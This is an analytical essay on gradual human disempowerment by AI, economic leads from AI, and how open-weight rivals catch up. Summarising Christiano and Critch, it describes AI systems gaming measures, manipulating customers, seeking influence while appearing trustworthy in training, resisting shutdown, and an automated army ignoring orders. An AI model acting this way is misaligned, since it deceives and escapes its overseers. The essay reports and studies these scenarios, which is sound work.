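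However, Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Norwegians still staff its ministries, police and army. No government has ever been able to do without its people entirely. Oil states are therefore good evidence that a government becomes less responsive when it needs its citizens less, but they can't show how unresponsive it would become if it didn't need them at all.

### When the economy, culture and government drift together

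*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from governments to the whole of society. It argues that people keep large social systems roughly in line with their wishes, partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because no economy, culture or government has ever been able to run without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that lacked it.

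Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. People therefore do most of the buying and most of the work. If firms like Bell replace their staff, those workers have less to spend, and more of the economy consists of automated firms supplying one another.

Existing rules speed up the change. Ames has to pay payroll taxes on its managers and follow employment law, while Bell doesn't have to do either for its AI. Young people who expect AI to take over management also stop training to be managers. After some years, Ames can't find good human managers even if it can afford them.

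Culture has had its own safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them. This limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. AI systems that can create and spread ideas among themselves would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Conversations that users posted and newspaper articles about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survived partly because models can easily reproduce it.

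In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson examines the paper and thinks it makes a great point about culture. Until now, a culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. Once AI does the work, a society could treat people terribly without becoming poorer or weaker than its neighbours.

A government depends on people for more than taxes. Its soldiers and officials can refuse an order, and its citizens can revolt. Automated police and armies would weaken both checks.

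Using whichever of the three systems still works well to repair the others can make people more dependent on it. Suppose the government taxes Bell and pays the former managers a basic income. They can afford furniture again, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the managers' income is safe only if the government can be trusted. Meanwhile, Bell can spend part of its profits lobbying for lower taxes, as tobacco companies spent theirs for decades to influence politicians and public opinion.

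These are plausible pressures, but the paper doesn't measure how strong they are. Pensioners already depend heavily on the state and do little paid work, yet rich democracies treat them rather well. They have votes, and their children care about them. Most workers also expect to be pensioners one day, so they have a selfish reason to keep pensions generous. That selfish reason disappears when few workers are left, but the votes and family ties might remain.

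*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. Mass unemployment could bring bank failures, riots or a change of government long before AI ran everything. This is a real weakness in the case for a slow, quiet decline, but the interruption could come late. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse only when few tasks remain for people, so voters would be most content while they still had the most power to change course.

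### When competition removes the managers

The story of Ames and Bell is a small version of one that the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies start selling AI that can do a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing then find that they can deal with each other faster than with anyone else, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, these companies have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with generous payoffs.

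For a time this looks wonderful, because goods become very cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and competition law gives them few grounds to intervene because it focuses on harm to consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them happy. By the time people understand that the web's goals differ from theirs, they depend on it too much to shut it down. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

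Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies and their banks, but some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies. Their economies boom, and the stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches much the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

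So fixing one company or one AI system may achieve little. If Bell's owners rehired their managers, another furniture maker would undercut them. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure on all companies, as well as make individual AI systems care about human welfare.

The story's weak point comes between the loss of the managers and the loss of the farmland. Competition explains why Bell puts AI in charge, but not why that AI would stop working for Bell's shareholders. An AI that paid them every dollar of profit could run the factory just as fast, and shareholders who need to eat would object to the destruction of farmland. Critch addresses this by assuming that nobody really knows what goals the companies' AI systems have, because developers trained them on whatever raised production.

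Competition might also favour companies that pay their owners nothing, since they can reinvest everything. Suppose one company earns 30% a year and reinvests all of it, while another pays out a sixth of its earnings and grows at 25%. After 20 years the first is about 2.2 times as large as the second. But the second has grown 87-fold and paid dividends throughout, so its shareholders are far richer than when they started, even though they have fallen behind the first company's. Competition alone can take away people's jobs and much of their influence, but it would lead to their extinction only if combined with AI systems that have harmful goals or owners who don't care what happens to everyone else.

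### When people can no longer correct course

Christiano explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) how AI systems might acquire such goals. He had argued a year earlier that a lone company was unlikely to race ahead of the world, and he didn't expect the catastrophe to begin with a sudden takeover either. His explanation starts with trial and error, which works only for goals people can measure. A police force can test which methods reduce reported crime, but it is much harder to test which methods prevent crime, because frightening victims into silence also reduces reports. AI would make trial and error far more powerful, so the difference between the measure and the real goal would matter more.

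Suppose Bell's owners train their AI to raise profits and customer ratings. At first it makes better chairs, but later it finds that manipulating customers raises the ratings more cheaply. The owners notice, forbid it and choose a better measure. This works for a while, and similar corrections have worked in real life. YouTube once designed its recommendation system to maximize clicks, then changed it to take account of viewer feedback.

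Christiano expects such repairs to get harder. Eventually the business becomes too complicated for its owners to understand, so they need other AI systems to find the problems and design new measures, and they have to train those systems on measurable results too. The owners get richer on paper, but they are surrounded by advisers who are good at telling them what they want to hear, and their money no longer changes anything in the world. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because for a time they really are better off. A country that sharply slows automation falls behind its rivals.

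In the second, worse half of the scenario, some AI systems may seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training, since good behaviour is the best way to get more responsibility, and a test for trustworthiness would reward whichever system was best at appearing trustworthy. They would stay useful until some crisis, such as a war or a large cyberattack, when so many automated systems failed at once that people couldn't recover. Christiano also imagines a quieter ending in which a general gives an order and the automated army ignores it.

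Christiano later described the point of no return in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, he argued, those workers are together far more powerful than their employers. People have nobody else to do the work, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back. This assumes that the AI workers share an interest in keeping their positions and would act on it together.

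Christiano's scenario depends on developers failing to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. In Drago and Laine's scenario, Ames's managers lose their bargaining power even if Bell's AI is perfectly obedient. Better alignment research could therefore prevent Christiano's catastrophe without preventing Drago and Laine's.

### Who owns the machines when wages fall

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart in which AI becomes more capable, companies use it widely, people lose their paid work, and then they can't afford basic necessities. The last step doesn't account for people living on something other than wages.

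That reply matters a great deal to Matthew Barnett, who expects people to keep their property in a world of powerful AI. But he also guesses, in a passage Drago and Laine quote, that there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live on before 2045, and about two in three before 2125. One of his reasons is that people have to eat, which sets a minimum price for their work, while AI has no such minimum.

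Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to the owners of capital, such as machines, land and shares. The poorer half of households receive 20 of the 60 units of wages but only 1 of the 40 units of capital income. AI then multiplies output by ten and cuts the share of output paid as wages to 1%, while everyone keeps the same share of total wages and of total capital.

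| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| All wages | 60 | 10 |
| All income from capital | 40 | 990 |
| Poorer half's wages | 20 | 3.3 |
| Poorer half's income from capital | 1 | 24.8 |
| Poorer half's total income | 21 | 28.1 |
| Poorer half's share of output | 21% | 2.8% |

The poorer half end up a third richer on average, even though they owned almost nothing at the start, but the households among them with no capital at all lose five sixths of their income. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, a third more money might buy less food and housing than before. The poorer half's share of the economy, and with it their influence over what the economy produces, falls by nearly nine tenths.

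The table's assumption that ownership stays as it was is optimistic. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that ownership would become steadily more unequal. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty, who wrote that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was probably wrong about the past. A hammer is worth little without a worker to use it, so when the rich bought more hammers, they also made workers more valuable. Once robots can use the hammers, more capital no longer raises wages, and the richest savers' share of wealth can keep growing.

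In Forethought's interview *will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell adds that the privatisation of returns is already concentrating wealth, because ordinary savers can rarely buy into a fast-growing company until it sells shares to the public, when much of its growth may be over. He also expects inheritance to matter far more, since nobody could work their way up.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, distinguishes the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from the claim that, if it does, a worldwide progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The second could be false even if the first is true. A government could copy Norway, for example, and buy shares on behalf of all its citizens while it still collects plenty of tax from their wages. This wouldn't require an international agreement, and a country with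 no AI companies of its own could buy shares in foreign ones.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments will do much of this. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that inequality fell sharply only after total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. They also warn that a country that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that doesn't. Neither point rules out a public fund, because a fund set up early only needs to stop inequality from growing, which is easier than reversing it. But its payments would still depend on a government that no longer needed its citizens.

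### What property and votes are worth

Owning things has not always been enough to keep power. David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the giant new source of wealth it created. English kings had once owned everything, and they ended up as figureheads.

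The aristocrats' decline is a rather comfortable precedent. They lost their position over several generations, and many of their descendants stayed rich. But they lost it to other people, whom they could marry, hire and sit beside in Parliament. An owner whose land or shares stand in the way of an automated economy would have to rely on largely automated courts and police, and on powerful AI systems having reasons to respect the law.

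Votes have a similar weakness. Drago and Laine borrow an example from McInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had the best weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and inequality fell as armies of foot soldiers replaced the charioteers. Ordinary people gained power when rulers needed them to fight. An army of drones would reverse that gain, and elections would then bind a government only if the people who controlled the drones chose to obey the result.

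Voters are still powerful today, while governments need their work and taxes. Voters could use that power to decide who may own automated weapons and who must approve their use. Rights they secure now are more likely to survive than rights they ask for after losing that power.

### Rules and AI advisers

Governments could also slow the process with regulation. A law might require every furniture maker to have a human approve large purchases, which would save Ames's managers by taking away Bell's advantage. But furniture makers in other countries can ignore the law, which is the problem in Critch's third version. Countries with strict labour laws and high taxes have stayed rich beside countries with neither, so the pressure to deregulate is not overwhelming today. It would be stronger if growth became explosive, because even a short delay could then leave a country far behind. An agreement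 among the biggest economies would remove most of this pressure, and it is at least imaginable because only a few large blocs would need persuading.

AI might also help people keep up with AI. If everyone had a loyal and brilliant AI adviser, Bell's shareholders could find out what their company was really doing, and voters could see through propaganda. Honest advisers would be a strong defence against the manipulation that Christiano fears, but they would help much less with competition. A loyal adviser to the owners of Ames would correctly tell them to dismiss their managers before the company went bankrupt. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily even if every AI does what its user wants.

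Advisers could do more if they helped people make joint decisions. The furniture makers might all prefer to keep some human managers if their rivals did too, and AI could make an agreement to do so easier to negotiate and check. Drago and Laine like this idea but expect AI to replace workers before the necessary technology and institutions are ready.

The obvious statistics on how far the process has gone can mislead. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that people who use AI to write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered, since the AI may just be doing valuable work for them. A better test is whether Bell's owners could still overrule or replace the AI, and what they would lose by doing so. By that test, they are in control as long as they could hire managers again and stay in business, which they probably couldn't do in a market full of rivals like Bell.

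### Which outcomes would be catastrophes

If Ames's managers lose their jobs but have a secure income and votes that still count, their status changes, which might be painful for those who were proud of their work. But they can still change the arrangement if they come to dislike it, and many would be glad of the free time.

Without deliberate reform, Drago and Laine's best case is a society like a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone would live well but nobody could move up in society. Power would come from family connections, such as having an uncle who had worked at OpenAI. Most people would mainly lose status, but the loss would be permanent, and future generations would inherit it without having had any say. In their worse case, a few families with vast fortunes would have unchecked power over everyone else. Humans would still be in charge of the world, but it would be a catastrophe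 for most people, because they would have no protection if one of those families turned cruel.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a case they call relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while AI systems make nearly all the important decisions. This case is the hardest to judge. They compare it to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways thriving but who have little influence in the countries where they live. They would count a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity could never again choose its own future. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live might disagree, but even contented people would be taking an enormous risk, because they could not protect their standard of living if the AI systems providing it changed.

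Absolute disempowerment, in which people can't get food, water or shelter in a booming economy, would be a catastrophe by any standard. So would the sudden collapse of automated systems in the second half of Christiano's scenario. These outcomes also require the most to go wrong. Wages would have to collapse, property and public payments would have to fail to replace them, and whoever or whatever controlled the machines would have to be willing to let people die.

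## When a head start fades and when it compounds

Much of the disagreement over who could dominate is about what happens to an early lead. Hanson and Christiano expect sharing and trade to keep rivals close, while Davidson showed how accelerating growth could widen a gap. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research institute RAND, built a model that allows either outcome. He uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

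The term describes a difference in wealth. Sytsma takes no position on whether the leader could turn that wealth into political or military control.

### Two blocs and four gaps

The model compares a leading bloc with a following one, though either could be a single country. AI in the model can do any job a person can, and it reliably does what its owners want. The leader starts with an advantage, perhaps from better laboratories or looser regulation, that lasts between 3 and 24 months. The model shows what happens to the resulting lead after that advantage fades.

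Sytsma tracks four gaps between the blocs. The technology gap is the difference in how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI each bloc has put to work per person. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centers and electricity that AI runs on, and the capital gap covers other machines and buildings.

He measures the gaps in logarithms. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. If hardware is plentiful and the initial advantage is over, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change each year by

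change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

λx is the rate at which the technology gap would grow or shrink by itself. It is negative if the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, and at −0.14 half the gap closes in about five years. λz does the same for deployment, and Sytsma always makes it negative because followers adopt AI too. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it widely, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use.

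The gaps in technology and deployment together determine how much richer the leader is per person. If investors build new factories as soon as they become worthwhile, a bloc that is 10% ahead in both is 21% richer. If factories take time to build, the income gap starts smaller and reaches the same size later. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays a growing lead but can't reverse it.

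### Three loops that can widen a lead

A lead grows whenever λx is above 0, because the leader can then use its AI to improve that AI faster than the follower can copy the results. At the top of Sytsma's range, this research feedback loop doubles the technology gap (in logarithms) about every 17 months.

A lead can also grow when λx is negative, through a deployment loop in which wider use improves AI and better AI encourages wider use. With plentiful hardware, this happens when

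β × ρ > λx × λz

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the lead grows. The table starts with a leader 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, and shows how many times as rich it is per person.

| Years | β = ρ = 0.1 | β = ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
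| 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 1.01 | 46 |

Copying is equally fast in both columns. The leader in the second column pulls away because it learns more from using its AI. It still takes about 32 years to become 100 times as rich as the follower, so a lead can grow for a long time before it becomes dramatic.

The third loop runs through hardware. When chips are scarce, a bloc can only use as much AI as it has the data centers to run. This slows the leader at first, but a richer bloc can also build more data centers, use more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. If investment in other machinery adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

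β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Here μ is how strongly extra income raises investment in hardware, and λh is the rate at which a hardware gap closes by itself. If λx and λh are both −0.2, β is 0.3 and μ is 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.015 and the right-hand side is 0.03, so the lead fades. If μ is 0.1 instead, the left-hand side is 0.03 and the right-hand side is 0.02, so the lead grows. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader if it quickly spends its new wealth on chips.

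### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich per person within 20 years. For comparison, Britain is now about 25 times as rich per person as Mali.

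Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month head start, compared with 62% after a two-year one.

Self-improving AI (λx above 0) was in 96% of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and those runs took about ten years on average to get there. Another 80 runs relied on the hardware loop and only two on the deployment loop alone. Sytsma explains that a bloc that keeps expanding its use of AI usually runs short of hardware, and its lead then depends on how fast it can build more.

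### How much the assumptions decide

The percentages depend heavily on the ranges sampled. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the draws were above 0, where a lead always grows in his model. This choice of range guaranteed that the lead would grow in roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. In the other 1,500 or so, the lead faded more than half the time, and only 82 runs, about 5%, reached a 100-fold gap.

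The model is much more useful for comparing these two groups than for estimating the chance of dominance. An extreme gap is likely within 20 years if AI research makes leads grow by themselves, but rare if it doesn't, even with generous assumptions about the other loops.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also shaky. Sytsma starts from research by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggesting that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast, and he uses four. He then assumes that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of it survives copying by the follower. Those assumptions give 0.53, which he rounds down. He offers no evidence for the quarter. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be 0.21, and about 41% of the draws would be above 0 instead of 63%.

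Another problem with the conversion is that research that runs four times as fast should widen a gap at a steady rate, but λx widens it faster the larger it already is. When λ is 0.5, a leader with 10% better technology adds about 5% to its advantage in a year, while a leader with technology 100 times better multiplies its advantage by ten. Sytsma acknowledges that some leads would stop growing at a very large but finite size if catching up became easier as the gap grew.

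At the other end of the range, −0.30 means half of a technology gap closes in a little over two years. Copying could be faster. If half the gap closed every six months, λx would be about −1.4, and with λz at −0.2, a lead would fade even if β and ρ were both 0.5.

Sytsma drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1 because he had no historical evidence for either. At the midpoints, β × ρ is 0.25, while λx × λz is only 0.108 even with the strongest brakes he allows. The deployment loop would therefore usually outweigh the brakes if hardware were unlimited. Scarce hardware is probably why so many leads still faded.

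Between 16% and 38% of runs diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap. In those runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer per person after 20 years, which is hardly dominance. A leader with a third of its rival's population would still have the smaller economy.

The model's blocs don't trade goods with each other, and copying happens at fixed rates instead of through particular sales, spies or migrating workers. Sytsma notes that trade could widen or narrow the gaps, and that a follower able to import AI products might have less reason to develop its own. He also leaves out alliances. Because he assumes competitive markets inside each bloc, the results can't show whether one company would come to dominate.

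### What a follower could do

Sytsma reran the extreme cases from the moment the leader became five times as rich as the follower, and let the follower respond in one of two ways. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and data center construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and rules on government purchases to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

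| Policy | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | under 1% | 10% |
| Medium containment | under 1% | 15% |
| Strong containment | under 1% | 19% |

Acting sooner helped. If the follower started early enough, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps that involved self-improving AI, and Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. The right-hand column covers only about 80 runs because few extreme gaps arose without self-improving AI.

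The policies do poorly against self-improving AI partly because of how Sytsma represents them. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can turn a growing technology gap into a shrinking one only if λx started below 0.06, and the range goes up to 0.50. He didn't simulate a follower stealing the leader's best model, which would close much of the gap at once. Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs, and a bloc that is already five times poorer may have little left to withhold.

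### Whether chips limit the research loop

Nearly all the extreme gaps involve self-improving AI, so the strength of the research feedback loop matters more than anything else in the model. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of compute to weaken this loop. They accept that it might be about as likely as not to keep accelerating if research needed only researchers. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and large experiments need many chips.

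Erdil and Barnett's argument depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1 or above, more of one input can always make up for a lack of the other, but below 1 the scarcer input eventually limits output. They know of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrow a figure of 0.7 for workers and machines in American manufacturing.

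The table shows what this would mean if thinking and experiments started out equally important and the number of chips stayed fixed.

| Research effort | Speed of progress, elasticity 0.7 | Speed of progress, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 32 |

At 0.7, even unlimited research effort would make progress only about five times as fast. Erdil and Barnett similarly conclude that a runaway loop would end before software became ten times as efficient.

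Erdil and Barnett also point out that AI software has improved unusually quickly, and that the compute for experiments has grown at about the same pace, by a factor of three to four a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but researchers might still be able to manage with fewer. A clever researcher can choose a better experiment or learn the same thing from a smaller one, while a factory worker can't do without a machine as easily. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is weak and don't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

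AI developers also take compute limits seriously. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully takes over its own development and the pace of progress depends only on compute. Progress could still be very fast if the developer had enough chips.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, a lead could still compound through the hardware loop, but more slowly. This would favour a country that can build chip factories and power stations over a company that only writes software. Denying chips to the leader would also do much more to limit its lead.

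### Evidence from inside the developers

Erdil and Barnett also argued that decades of better programming tools had never made research dramatically faster. That was a reasonable point in 2025, but the evidence has since changed. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

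The estimate uses a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed for rating how far AI has automated each research task. AI "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human help.

If Claude instantly did the 26% of research work that it leads, and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because people need time to check what it produces. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

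METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

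*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence so far that the research loop has started, but it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help competitors.

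AI progress can speed up suddenly for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, around when developers began training models to reason at length. METR thinks factors other than AI also contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, though it guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration.

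Researchers disagree about how much faster people must work before overall progress doubles. Anthropic claimed that this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing at the time, or about a 40-fold gain in all. Redwood Research discusses this claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough.

Redwood's lower figure doesn't rule out the ceiling that Erdil and Barnett expect. With an elasticity of 0.7 and the same assumptions as in the table, doubling the speed of progress takes about 5.4 times as much research effort, but progress can never become more than about five times as fast. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a feedback loop that keeps accelerating and with one that is soon limited by a shortage of chips.

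### Forecasts for 2027

In their November forecast for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's findings that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

They expect automated researchers in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Adjusting their main model to fit METR's estimate gives a date of February 2027 for automated researchers, extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

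The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them rely on information about one company. The forecast also assumes that developers won't deliberately slow down much, which may already be wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety and self-improvement concerns. Rivals can catch up if the leader pauses alone, but if all of them pause together, the leader keeps its discoveries and has less chance to compound them.

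Even a strong research loop might not make λx positive. Suppose AI lets the leader progress at twice the old rate, while a follower with slightly worse AI progresses at 1.8 times the old rate. Without copying, the lead would grow each year by about ten weeks of progress at the old rate, so the follower could gradually close the gap by copying three months' worth a year. A follower with no useful AI would stay at the old rate and have to copy a full year's worth every year to keep the lead from growing.

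## How quickly rivals catch up today

In early December 2026, the best AI model that anyone could download was about as capable as the best closed model of three months earlier. Its developer is Chinese, as are most makers of open-weight models. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, but they have stayed close partly through clever engineering and partly by copying.

### How followers copy

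Leading AI developers give rivals useful information just by publishing research and selling products. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to rebuilding AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about the system was public. Several developers likewise made reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A leader can stop publishing papers, but selling a product still reveals that it can be built, so rivals know where to focus their effort.

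Staff also take methods with them when they change jobs. A leading company can't forbid this, but it can pay people to stay. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for local prices. Researchers move to the richest companies as well as from them, so these moves may help leading companies as much as their rivals.

Training on a rival's outputs, often called distillation, probably helps followers most. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower match a leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. Very small distilled models lose much of the original's ability. R1 solved about 80% of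 the problems from a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 73% and one with 1.5 billion solved 29%.

An open-weight release gives rivals a finished model, and the developer can never take it back. Leaders can avoid this by keeping their parameters private, as today's leaders do. They can't stop followers from releasing models to one another, but they can study those models too.

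A leading developer can't stop rivals from discovering techniques on their own. DeepSeek, for example, worked out how to store what a model has read in less memory and how to train it by trial and error with less computing. However, testing new ideas takes a lot of computing, so Epoch AI expects the richest developers to make more of these discoveries.

A rival could close the gap overnight by stealing the leader's trained model, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters think China could probably do this. Better security makes theft harder but can't rule it out. A rival that stole only the model would still need chips to run it and the know-how to train its successor, or the rival would soon start to fall behind again.

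American developers have recently tried hardest to stop distillation. The crackdown began in September, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Chinese researchers say that new OpenAI and Anthropic models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give suspicious accounts weaker answers. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the American lead was three to six months and could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible.

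The US government is also cutting off the chips that followers need to use what they copy. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires data centers in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to get a licence before they host advanced chips for Chinese users. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the chip curbs and the crackdown on distillation are already delaying GLM-5.5, the next major model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

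A company can block suspicious customers, but only a government can tell a data center in Malaysia whom to serve. The chip rule also doesn't hold back a leader's American rivals, so it could help a country or bloc pull ahead but would do little for a single company trying to get ahead of all the others.

### How far behind they are

The three-month figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka takes an open model's score on a broad index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

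The measured lag depends on which release date is counted. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and released its parameters on November 4. Kimi was 52 days behind on the first date and 64 days behind on the second. The choice of index also matters. On another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi scored higher at launch than Fable 5.1 and lower only than Claude Opus 5.5.

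Other researchers match open models to older closed ones in much the same way but use different tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that Epoch AI built for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more comparisons, including one of how well models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

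| Date | Ability | Source | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | Hacking | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Mid-2026 | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
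| December 2026 | General | Raschka | 3 months |

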